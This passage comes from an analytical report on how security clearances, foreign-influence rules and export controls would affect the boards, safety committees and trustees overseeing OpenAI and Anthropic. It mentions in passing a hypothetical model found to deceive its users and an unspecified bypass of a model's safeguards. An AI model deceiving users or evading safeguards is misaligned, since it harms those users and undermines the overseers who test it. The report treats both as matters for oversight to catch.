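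The company could let either body halt the deployment and require both to agree before it restarts. This rule would sometimes interrupt useful work without good cause, which the customer might not accept. But neither the directors who had read the report nor those who hadn't could keep a dangerous system running on their own.

### What the board gains and what it gives up

Without cleared outside directors, only managers and the customer know what happens on a classified contract, and both usually want it to continue. A cleared committee adds a few people who can read the file and have less at stake. This improves oversight even if they can tell their colleagues very little.

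It matters who the three are, though. The chief executive and the chair will normally need clearances anyway. If both are on the board, the board might have chosen only one of the three, and the chief executive would be judging his own contract. Lockheed Martin avoids this by keeping its committee fully independent of management.

The drawback is that the government helps decide which directors can cast informed votes. It can refuse a clearance or find that a director has no need to know, and in this example it is also the customer. This matters even if the government does nothing improper, because retired officers and former officials are the easiest people to clear and may well sympathise with the military's needs. Three of the five members of Lockheed Martin's committee had that background. Such people bring expertise that most boards lack, but an AI company that filled its committee with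 them would lose some of the outside perspective it recruited its other directors for.

A cleared committee still seems better than none, provided it advises the board and can order a temporary halt but leaves the final decision to the board. AI companies also need to delegate less than aircraft makers do. Most of what matters about a secret aircraft may be classified, but a model on a military network often closely resembles one the company sells to the public, so uncleared directors can learn much about its dangers from ordinary tests.

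### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

No public record shows that any of the four members of the Foundation's safety committee holds a current clearance for OpenAI's work. If Nakasone, the obvious candidate, were the only one cleared, his three colleagues would have to accept or reject his advice without being able to check it. OpenAI's directors were in much the same position in 2023, when they couldn't verify what managers told them.

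OpenAI could copy Lockheed Martin by setting up a committee of directors with security clearances at the Group, which is closer to the classified work. Nakasone and D'Angelo could serve on it because they sit on both the Group's and the Foundation's boards. They would then share their judgement, but not the classified details, with the Foundation's safety committee. If that committee decides by simple majority and all four members attend, a halt takes three votes, so Nakasone and D'Angelo would have to persuade either Kolter or Christiano.

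Kolter's special information right doesn't solve this, because a state agreement can't authorise anyone to give him a classified briefing. Clearing Kolter as well would help more than clearing another director of the Group, because he chairs the committee and has no duty to the Group's shareholders. Clearing him would probably mean clearing the Foundation too, with the burdens that brings.

Until then, the committee can still use its power over models when the evidence is unclassified. If OpenAI's own tests show that a model deceives its users, the committee can order a change without knowing which military unit uses the model.

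### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's committee has only two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. If Anthropic has or takes on classified work and only one of them holds a clearance, that member would be the committee's only source of information about it. If both are cleared and disagree, the committee can't act, because one vote of two isn't a majority. Anthropic would do better to add at least one more independent director with a clearance, or to send a tied vote to the full board with an unclassified summary.

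The choice of committee members also affects the Trust. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan joined the board as the Trust's appointee, so the trustees would have an indirect voice in a classified decision through him. But Liddell could end up as the only cleared member, perhaps because Narasimhan runs Novartis, a Swiss company, and investigators would have to examine his foreign ties. Liddell, rather than Narasimhan, would then cast the committee's informed vote.

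Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trustees depend heavily on the directors they elect to understand the risks. But when a director's decision involved classified work, the trustees would have to judge his performance without seeing the evidence he acted on, and he couldn't lawfully defend himself by showing it to them.

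## What would a clearance ask of a part-time trustee, and what happens if the trustee is not a US citizen?

A trustee who wanted to read the classified evidence behind a director's decision would need a clearance. One hypothetical member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a US citizen who runs a health charity with staff in twelve countries, makes eight foreign trips a year for it, and gives the Trust a day or two a month. The clearance process would take less of her working time than people might expect, but she would have to disclose a great deal and wait a long time, since a Top Secret clearance now takes about eight months on average. A trustee who is not a US citizen would have almost no route to a clearance, and rules on foreign influence and on exports would also start to matter.

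### Who could sponsor her?

The trustee can't apply for a clearance herself. Under Part 117, a contractor has to decide that her access to classified information is essential to a classified contract, and then request the clearance. The contractor must keep these requests to a minimum and can't build up "a cache of cleared employees" in case they prove useful.

According to the text on eCFR, a contractor also can't request clearances for anyone except its employees and consultants. Trustees aren't employees, and the rule defines a consultant as someone under contract and "compensated directly" for professional or technical help, so an unpaid trustee wouldn't qualify as a consultant. Anthropic could pay a trustee a consulting fee, but that would be hard to reconcile with its description of the trustees as financially disinterested.

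Two other routes don't require the trustee to be paid. If DCSA decided that she was one of Anthropic's key management personnel and needed a clearance, the company would request one on that basis. An agency could also clear her directly as its own adviser, outside Part 117. Eligibility doesn't depend on pay. The University of California's regents, for instance, serve without a salary, and their chair still needs a clearance.

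The need-to-know requirement is a much bigger obstacle, because a trustee who helps choose directors does no work on a classified contract. Politics is another obstacle. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. While those measures last, it is hard to imagine the Defense Department sponsoring a trustee. An intelligence agency with a warning to pass on seems a likelier sponsor.

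### The questionnaire and the investigation

A trustee who found a sponsor would fill in Standard Form 86, the government's questionnaire for national security positions. Applicants generally list ten years of homes and jobs and seven years of foreign travel. Some questions, including those about serious crimes, have no time limit.

The foreign sections are short for most people, but this trustee would have to account for about 56 trips. She would also have to list foreigners with whom she has close or continuing contact, probably including several of her senior staff. Her dealings with foreign officials would have to be listed too, except for routine ones such as visa applications. A charity that vaccinates children usually works through health ministries, so she might need years of old diaries to answer accurately.

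Anthropic's facility security officer would then check that the form was complete. The officer has to tell her in writing that the company will use her answers for no other purpose, and may not share them within the company. An employee of the company she oversees would still have read a detailed account of her life.

Investigators use automated record checks where they can, and interview people about anything that might cause concern. They don't repeat checks from an earlier investigation if the result can't have changed, such as confirming a degree. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

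### How officials would judge her

DCSA decides whether an applicant is eligible by applying Security Executive Agent Directive 4, a set of thirteen guidelines in force since 2017. They cover matters such as debts, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Officials are supposed to weigh the whole person, so a problem under one guideline doesn't automatically lead to a refusal.

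The guideline on foreign influence would probably matter most for the head of an international charity. It covers relationships and property abroad that someone could use to pressure her. A friendship with a Danish epidemiologist would hardly concern anyone, but a deputy whose brother worked for a hostile country's security service might.

Another guideline covers outside activities, including work for foreign organisations, "whether compensated or volunteer". It also covers work for groups that publish on defence or foreign affairs, so a trustee employed by a think tank might have to explain that job too.

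### How long it would take

At a meeting with contractors on 2 September 2026, a date that ExecutiveGov gives, DCSA presented its latest processing times for industry. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported these averages:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
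| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

For both levels, officials now spend longer deciding a case than investigators spend on the inquiry.

It is hard to tell whether the wait is growing. In March, ClearanceJobs (2026) reported total times of 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances generally grew longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. But the investigation alone has become faster, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). For the fastest 90% of cases in the tier that includes Top Secret, DCSA had cut the time from 157 days to 60. However, DCSA's backlog rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000.

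The slowest cases matter here because someone with dozens of foreign trips is more likely than most to be among them. The 60-day and 97-day figures cover different groups, one all of DCSA's cases and the other only industry cases. If they covered the same group, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days for the investigation alone. The real number could be quite different, but the estimate still suggests that the average is a poor basis for planning.

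If the trustee's one-year term and her application both began on 1 January, she would, on the average timetable, receive a Top Secret clearance on 1 September, with four months of her term left. She would receive a Secret clearance on 17 July.

There are several ways to shorten the wait:

- DCSA can grant temporary eligibility if it has found nothing adverse so far. This normally lasts no more than a year, which happens to be a trustee's whole term.
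- Part 117 lets a contractor start the process for a future employee who has accepted a written job offer. If DCSA allowed the same for trustees, the Trust could choose new members well before their terms began.
- Someone who already holds a suitable clearance usually doesn't need a new investigation. The Performance Accountability Council reports that transfers within the Defense Department take about two days.

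Trustees can be re-elected, which strengthens the case for clearing them. The Trust's chair has served since 2023, and a clearance that took eight months would seem much more worthwhile for three years of service than for one.

### Living with a clearance

The trustee's non-disclosure agreement would bind her for life even if she served for only a year.

The government would also enrol her in continuous vetting. Officials used to reinvestigate people every five years or so, but they now run automated checks on records for as long as a person holds a clearance. An unexplained debt or an arrest can set off an alert. At the September meeting, contractors complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs, and that DCSA gave no reliable timetable for resolving them. If an alert appeared in the trustee's eighth month, she might well finish her term before anyone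 resolved it.

Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, a trustee with a clearance would normally have to report foreign travel before she left, unless it was official US business, which charity work is not. She would also have to report continuing relationships with foreigners that involved affection or personal obligation, and any contact that looked like an approach by a foreign intelligence service. She wouldn't usually have to report casual contact, such as chatting to other guests at a conference. If each travel report took half an hour, eight trips a year would take four hours to report, which is tolerable.

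A clearance might do more serious harm to her charity. Some of its partners might mistake her for a spy if they learned that she was reporting her travel and some of her relationships to the US government. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan in its search for Osama bin Laden, and real vaccinators faced suspicion and violence afterwards. She needn't publicise the clearance, but she would be wise to consider this risk before filling in the form.

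She could withdraw at any point, but Part 117 would require the contractor to report this and her reason.

### If the trustee is not a citizen

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, limits ordinary clearances to US citizens. Permanent residents don't qualify, however long they have lived in the country. An agency with a compelling reason can make a narrow exception for a foreigner with special expertise, but that person can't see anything the US government wouldn't release to their own country, and investigators must be able to check the last ten years of their life.

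For contractors, this exception takes the form of a limited access authorization. According to eCFR, DCSA can grant one only in "rare circumstances", and all of these must be true:

- The person has unique or unusual skills.
- A specific government contract urgently needs those skills.
- No cleared or clearable US citizen is readily available.

A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract has to approve the request. A trustee would struggle to meet these conditions because her skill is judgement about a whole company rather than, say, fluency in a rare language that a contract requires. The Trust would also probably have other members who are US citizens.

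Even if she received a limited authorization, she would learn little that mattered for her role, because it stops at Secret and excludes intelligence information and data on nuclear weapons. If the FBI or the National Security Agency knew that a foreign government was trying to steal Claude's weights, much of that information would probably be intelligence. She would probably also be denied access to a classified test of whether the model could help design a nuclear weapon. DCSA also can't give a non-citizen temporary access while she waits.

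### Dual nationals and allied clearances

A US citizen with a second nationality goes through the ordinary clearance process. Under Directive 4, dual citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself. Officials look for signs that the person would put the other country's interests first or has hidden the connection. An applicant may also hold a second passport but should disclose it, and using it instead of a US passport to enter or leave the United States can count against her.

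A foreign trustee with a clearance from an allied country is in a much weaker position than a trustee with dual US citizenship. The United States and its allies accept each other's clearances for some purposes, such as official visits, but the visitor is usually working for her own government or one of its contractors. A trustee with a British or Australian clearance would not gain an American one by joining the Trust.

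The one small concession in Part 117 lets a citizen of a NATO country see NATO information if DCSA gets a certificate from her government, but only for work on a specific NATO contract. That would be of little use to a trustee. Allied nationality might help in other ways, because the United States releases more information to close allies and can more easily check an applicant's history in those countries. Naturalisation is more dependable, though it takes years.

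These clearance rules don't stop a non-citizen from serving as a trustee. If DCSA treated her as one of Anthropic's key management personnel, the company could try to exclude her by resolution, as it could with a citizen.

### When a non-citizen's vote counts as foreign influence

The US government may worry about a trustee's power over a company even if it can't clear her. It uses the test of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to decide whether a foreign interest could steer the company in a way that endangers classified information or work. A company that fails the test can't receive a facility clearance until it has dealt with the problem.

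Part 117 counts anyone who isn't a "citizen or national of the United States" as a foreign interest. This includes permanent residents, however long they have lived in the US, and puts them in the same category as foreign ministries. It doesn't include dual nationals with US citizenship. The Trust is an American entity, so having a member who is a foreign interest doesn't by itself make the Trust one.

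A company is under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management in a harmful way. Under ISOO's directive to agencies, influence over the election of even one director can be enough. According to eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, this power counts even if the foreign interest isn't using it yet. A trustee who never sees classified information could therefore still affect Anthropic's clearance.

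The corresponding passage in Part 117 is narrower because it uses "foreign government" where the directive uses "foreign interest". Under a literal reading, a private person's vote would count only if a government could exercise power through her. The difference may be unintentional, since Part 117 was written to be consistent with the directive, and DCSA would probably apply the wider version. But Anthropic would have a decent argument that an independent scholar with no ties to her government is not the kind of threat the test is meant to address.

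### One non-citizen among five trustees

Suppose the Trust has its planned five trustees, four are US citizens and one is not, and three votes are enough to elect a director.

The non-citizen can't elect or block anyone by herself. Her vote decides the outcome only when the other four trustees split two against two, which happens in six of the sixteen ways they can vote. If each of the four were equally likely to vote either way, her vote would be decisive 37.5% of the time, as would every other trustee's. Trustees who talk before they vote will agree far more often than this assumes, so the true figure is surely lower.

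Two non-citizen trustees voting together would decide the outcome 75% of the time under the same assumption. Three voting together could elect directors without any citizen's support.

So one trustee clearly has influence over the election of a director, but it is much harder to argue that she has the power to direct Anthropic's management. Her influence could outlast her one-year term, though. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic plans to move to staggered three-year terms for directors once most of its founders have gone.

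If Anthropic held or wanted a facility clearance, it would report its foreign connections on Standard Form 328, which has long included a question about foreign power over the choice of directors. DCSA would then judge how much risk the trustee posed, considering the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, any security agreements between the two countries, how sensitive the information is, and how much influence the foreign interest has. A trustee from Australia would therefore be easier to accept than one from China, even if both had the same vote and equally good intentions.

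DCSA could choose from several remedies if the concern is influence rather than ownership. Anthropic's board could pass a special resolution, make particular directors responsible for security, or set up an executive committee to oversee classified work. A voting trust, which some foreign-owned contractors have, would be disproportionate for a trustee with one vote in five.

The non-citizen could also stay out of votes on directors. This would remove almost all of the concern, but also the main reason for having her as a trustee. With only four people voting, the Trust could deadlock. A resolution and a security committee seem much better for a single trustee from an allied country, though DCSA might reasonably want more if there were three non-citizens.

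If a non-citizen became a trustee after Anthropic had a facility clearance, the company would have to report any material change. It could normally keep the clearance while it negotiated a remedy in good faith, as long as classified information was not at risk. If Anthropic neither had nor wanted classified work, the current test wouldn't apply, though the procurement rule proposed in May 2026 could raise the same question for larger unclassified contracts.

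### Showing technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it

Unlike the clearance rules, export law can cover a company's own secrets. The Commerce Department restricts exports of some civilian technology that could have military uses. Its regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows an Australian colleague a controlled design, that counts much as if she had sent it to Australia.

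Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. The United States lets allies have much technology that it denies to China. A summary of safety tests would be much less likely to contain controlled technology than a technical account of how engineers trained the model.

The export rules define foreigners differently from the FOCI test. They do not treat US permanent residents or people granted asylum in the United States as foreign persons. The table shows how a trustee's status changes which rules apply.

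| Trustee's status | Clearance | Foreign interest under FOCI? | Foreign person for deemed exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including a dual national | Ordinary route | No | No |
| US permanent resident | Limited access only | Yes | No |
| Citizen of an allied country, without US residency | Limited access only | Yes | Yes, but often no licence needed |
| Citizen of a rival country, without US residency | Limited access only, and less of it | Yes | Yes, and more often a licence needed |

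### The restrictions of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied these rules to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and was available to a smaller group of users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence for any export of either model, "including deemed export", to any country or "foreign person", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement had no exemption for citizens of close allies, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

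According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 that afternoon and disabled both models for all customers, because it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the response excessive.

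Anthropic described the people affected as foreign nationals, but Lutnick put "foreign person" in quotation marks, which suggests he meant the term as the export regulations define it. If so, employees with permanent residency could lawfully have kept using the models. Anthropic may not have had time to determine this on a Friday evening.

Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's lawyers note in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that his second letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5. Four days later, on 30 June, the administration lifted the restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable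 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted the order's legal basis. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before challenging it. Anthropic has told investors that the government could take similar action again.

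Anthropic hasn't said what the order meant for its trustees. As worded, it barred a trustee who was a foreign person from trying either model without a licence. The exemption of 26 June may not have helped her, because it covered employees and trustees aren't employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that deemed exports can also involve contractors and affiliates. She could probably still have read summaries of test results, since that isn't access to the model. But she might well have wanted a demonstration that week, to judge for herself whether the government's alarm was justified.

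AI companies could prepare for this with little effort by asking new overseers, in confidence, whether they are foreign persons under the export rules, and drafting a licence application for anyone who is. If a company waits until an order arrives, it may have only minutes to work out whom it can still lawfully show its models to.

### Helen Toner

Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023, is publicly described as Australian. OpenAI had no known classified contract at the time, so her citizenship had no obvious effect on her work as a director. But suppose she had held only Australian citizenship, without US residency, and OpenAI had already had its 2026 Pentagon agreement and a facility clearance.

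She could have stayed on the board, but she would have been ineligible for an ordinary clearance, and an Australian one wouldn't have replaced it. The NATO concession wouldn't have helped either, because Australia isn't a NATO member. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to exclude her from classified information.

Her vote would have raised a harder question than any of the trustees' votes in the example. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, the smallest possible majority. If the decision needed a majority of the whole board, it would have failed without her, or without any one of the other three. At a cleared company, a foreign citizen would then have cast a necessary vote to dismiss the official with ultimate authority over its classified work, and it would have been difficult to claim that her influence over OpenAI's management was only theoretical. There is no evidence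 that Australia's government was involved, though, and DCSA would presumably have given weight to Australia's alliance with the United States.

Export law probably didn't stop OpenAI from showing her GPT-4 in 2023, because the Commerce Department had not yet claimed that giving someone access to a model was an export. Under an order like the one Anthropic received, OpenAI would have needed a licence to let her try a new model before she voted on its release.

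## Would vetting give the government or the company a hold over the trustees?

A trustee with a security clearance would depend on both Anthropic and the government for it. Anthropic's staff would probably handle her paperwork and might have to report on her conduct, and the government could refuse, delay or revoke the clearance. Anthropic's hold over her would be awkward because she is supposed to help oversee the company, but the rules for foreign-owned contractors offer a way to weaken that hold. The government's hold would be harder to weaken because courts mostly decline to review clearance decisions.

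### What the company would control

The contractor usually sponsors a clearance, so Anthropic would influence the trustee's access from the start. Even after she had a clearance, "an authorized holder" of the information would decide whether she had a need to know it, according to Part 117 on eCFR. Inside a company, that holder is often a manager, who could decide that she doesn't need to know about a classified project, and might well be right.

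The company could also end her access without accusing her of anything. Part 117 covers cases where a contractor closes a person's access only because the work no longer requires it.

The chief executive would probably be the senior management official, and so would choose the person who keeps a trustee's records. That official appoints both the facility security officer and the insider threat official. The security officer would check the trustee's questionnaire, keep her clearance status up to date and pass on reports about her, but wouldn't have the government's investigation file.

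The insider threat programme could give the company more of a hold over a trustee. Contractors must gather and report information that suggests someone might misuse their access, and Part 117 defines an insider as cleared "contractor personnel" with access to any government or company resource, including networks. It is unclear whether an unpaid trustee counts as personnel. If she does, the company would have a reason to monitor how she uses its systems. If an engineer then sent her a memo about weak security, like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner gave to OpenAI directors in 2023, an official appointed by the chief executive might see it before she had decided what to do.

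### Must the company report on its own overseers?

A contractor must give DCSA adverse information about its cleared employees, such as signs that someone may not protect secrets properly. It can't report rumour or innuendo, but it must report real concerns even after the employee has left.

The wording doesn't clearly cover directors or trustees. It refers to "any of their employees", and although Part 117 treats consultants as employees for security purposes, it has no such provision for outside directors. A contractor must report changes among its key management personnel, but those reports cover details such as names, citizenship and clearance levels, not conduct. Read literally, the rule would not require Anthropic to report a problem such as a trustee's gambling debts.

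DCSA probably wouldn't accept that reading for a director it had required to hold a clearance. A rule that covered engineers but not the directors above them would make little sense. Contractors must also report changes that might affect the company's own clearance, and serious doubts about such a director could affect it. The literal reading is stronger for a trustee, who belongs to a separate body.

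This uncertainty creates a risk of defamation claims against the company. Part 117 cites a 1967 appeals-court case, *Becker v. Philco*, for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defaming an employee in a report the rules require. If the rules don't require reports on trustees, a trustee could argue that the company doesn't have this protection.

Managers would be reporting on someone who helps choose their supervisors, whereas at most companies they report on people they supervise. Suppose a trustee drinks too much at a company dinner the same week the Trust is considering replacing a director whom management likes. The security officer might honestly believe he has to report it. The trustee might never learn who complained, because the Privacy Act lets the government withhold the identity of a source it promised confidentiality. Even if DCSA took no action, she would know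 that the people she oversees could start an inquiry into her private life.

The law offers some protection against malicious reports. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a federal appeals court said an FBI employee could sue over reports that colleagues knew were false, but not over the clearance decision itself. He later lost for lack of evidence. His case was about discrimination in a government agency, so it offers only limited guidance on a private company's report about a trustee.

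Part 117 also requires contractors to have a graduated scale of penalties for employees who break the security rules, and to tell the government which penalty they imposed. It would be strange for Anthropic to discipline someone who elects its directors. If a trustee left classified papers in a taxi, the other trustees would be better placed than Anthropic to decide whether she should remain a trustee, and the government would decide whether to end her access.

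### What *Egan* lets the government do

The government's power over clearances rests largely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his past drinking problems and his criminal record, part of which he had left off his job application. His job required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He took his case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

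The Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the Navy had good reasons to refuse one. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. Officials have to predict how a person will behave, and they may grant access only when it is clearly consistent with national security, so doubts count against the applicant. He added that courts had traditionally been reluctant to interfere in such matters unless Congress had specifically provided otherwise.

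*Egan* is narrower than people sometimes assume. It concerned an administrative board's powers under a statute, and Egan didn't claim that the Navy had punished him for his opinions. Later that year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. Judges have disagreed ever since about how to reconcile the two decisions.

For an official who wants leverage over a trustee, delaying her clearance is in some ways more useful than refusing it. Ordinary cases already take so long that she couldn't easily tell a deliberate delay from a backlog, and she would have no decision to appeal in the meantime.

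### The hearing for contractors' staff

Contractors' employees have more protection than *Egan* alone would suggest. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his clearance and his job on the word of informants he couldn't question. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which set up a hearing process for contractors' employees and remains in force.

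When the Defense Department proposes to deny or revoke a contractor employee's clearance, it normally sends a written statement of reasons. The employee has 20 days to answer and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. She can bring a lawyer at her own expense and question witnesses. The losing side can appeal to a board. This is a real hearing, although the judge and the board are part of the Defense Department. The head of the department can personally bypass it in rare cases where a hearing would endanger national security.

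An unpaid trustee might have trouble using this process. The department's Directive 5220.6 covers people who need a clearance for private-sector employment, so she might have to argue that her role qualifies. Under the directive, a case also generally ends when the person no longer needs access, unless the hearing has started, a decision has been issued, or a person with a suspended clearance asks in writing to continue. Anthropic could therefore end her appeal by withdrawing its sponsorship early enough, without saying anything against her.

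If an agency had cleared her as its own adviser, she would instead use that agency's review under Executive Order 12968. The order entitles her to a written explanation, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

Temporary eligibility is the quickest way to give a new trustee access, but also the easiest for the government to take away. Under Part 117, if DCSA withdraws it, the withdrawal doesn't count as a denial or revocation and "may not be appealed".

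### Mark Zaid's clearance

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and the Republican Liz Cheney. It also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented government whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint about Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment.

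Zaid sued in May. His lawyer, Abbe Lowell, later told an appeals court that Zaid had been given no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. On 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the clearance while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) quotes Ali describing the revocation as "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers". Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance* reports that Ali thought Zaid was likely to win his claim that the government had retaliated against him for protected speech.

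The injunction protects Zaid but not the 14 other people the order targeted, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. The government said it would comply but, as Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* notes, left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke his clearance again for new reasons.

The government appealed, and much of the argument on 14 May 2026 was about whether courts could review the decision. That day, the same three judges also heard the government's appeal over orders against several large law firms. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a government lawyer told the judges the president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because they had refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review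 it. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

The law firms' case still seemed to be undecided on 19 November, when their lawyer, Paul Clement, discussed what might follow a divided opinion (Simson 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). Zaid's appeal was probably undecided too, since the court had grouped the cases together.

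If the government wins on this point, a trustee who lost her clearance in retaliation for a vote would have no remedy in court. If Zaid wins, she might have one, but it could come too late. Zaid waited about nine months for his injunction, three-quarters of a trustee's one-year term. He also had unusually good evidence, because the president had announced the decision himself and no agency had reviewed Zaid individually. An official who wanted to punish a trustee quietly could cite her foreign contacts instead, and a judge would find it much harder to call that a pretext.

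### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government would be most tempted to use its power to revoke a trustee's clearance in a conflict like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

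Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. In August, a California judge struck down a designation made under one law, finding that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

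The reported dispute was over contracts and models, not anyone's clearance. But suppose a trustee had held a Pentagon-sponsored clearance that February, and the Trust was about to elect a director who supported Anthropic's refusal. Officials could have suspended her clearance, or left a routine alert about her finances unresolved for months. She could still have voted, but without access to the classified part of the evidence.

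The government has much stronger ways to put pressure on Anthropic than threatening a trustee's clearance, as its supply-chain and export orders showed. But a threat to a clearance puts the pressure on one person, and its strength depends on what else she needs the clearance for. The head of a health charity would lose some briefings, while a retired officer who advises defence companies could lose much of her income. The government may therefore be able to put the most pressure on the people it can clear most easily.

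### Directors who answer to the government at foreign-owned contractors

The strongest evidence that overseers with clearances can be independent comes from American defence contractors with foreign owners. The government lets these companies do classified work if Americans with clearances keep the secrets from the owner. Part 117 sets out four main arrangements that change who sits on the board.

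| Arrangement | What the foreign owner keeps | Who limits the owner's power |
|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement | Board representation, without effective control of the company | At least one cleared outside director |
| Special security agreement | A direct voice in the business, but no majority on the board | Cleared outside directors |
| Proxy agreement | The shares, but not the votes | Proxy holders, who vote the shares |
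| Voting trust | The financial benefit, but not legal title to the shares | Voting trustees, who hold the title and vote |

Proxy holders and voting trustees have the most power. They join the company's board and exercise the owner's rights with "complete freedom to act independently". The agreement can require the owner's approval for some large decisions, such as selling most of the company's assets, merging it or filing for bankruptcy. Outside directors have a narrower job. They serve on the board with the owner's representatives and make sure the owner stays away from the classified work.

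All these overseers must be US citizens who live in the United States and qualify for the same level of clearance as the company. They can't have had earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. This is a much stricter test than OpenAI or Anthropic uses. If OpenAI were a foreign-owned contractor, Paul Christiano could not join as an outside director because he used to work there.

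They serve on the board's permanent security committee, which oversees the protection of classified information and makes sure the company investigates violations. The security firm ISI says the committee should meet at least quarterly.

The facility security officer also advises the committee and works under its authority. Managers need the agreement of the committee's chair to appoint or replace the officer. A chief executive therefore can't act alone to dismiss an officer who is too loyal to the overseers, or to install one who will look for reasons to report them. Trustees at an AI company would not have this protection under the ordinary rules.

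Each company's agreement with the government, rather than Part 117, sets who pays these overseers and who can dismiss them. Typically the company pays their fees, and the foreign owner nominates them but can't remove an outside director without the Defense Department's approval. Having a company pay its own overseers isn't ideal, but it matters less when neither the company nor its owner can dismiss them at will.

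It is much less clear that outside directors are independent of the government. Paul Michaels, a security consultant whom ISI quotes, says the shareholder selects these directors, who are then "tasked to look out for DCSA's interests". ISI says their duty to protect classified work takes priority if it conflicts with their ordinary duties to the company, though this is a practitioner's view and a court might disagree. DCSA approves them, offers them training and meets their committee at least once a year. The committee sends the agency a yearly report on any violations and on changes to key board members, with the reasons. A member who loses her clearance no longer qualifies for the post.

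This closeness is deliberate, because these directors' job is to resist the foreign owner, and the government wants them to succeed. An AI company's trustees might have to resist the government itself, for example by electing directors who would refuse a particular military use. Foreign-owned contractors are therefore weak evidence that cleared trustees would stay independent of the government, though they are good evidence that clearances needn't make overseers dependent on a company.

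### Nonprofits that do classified work

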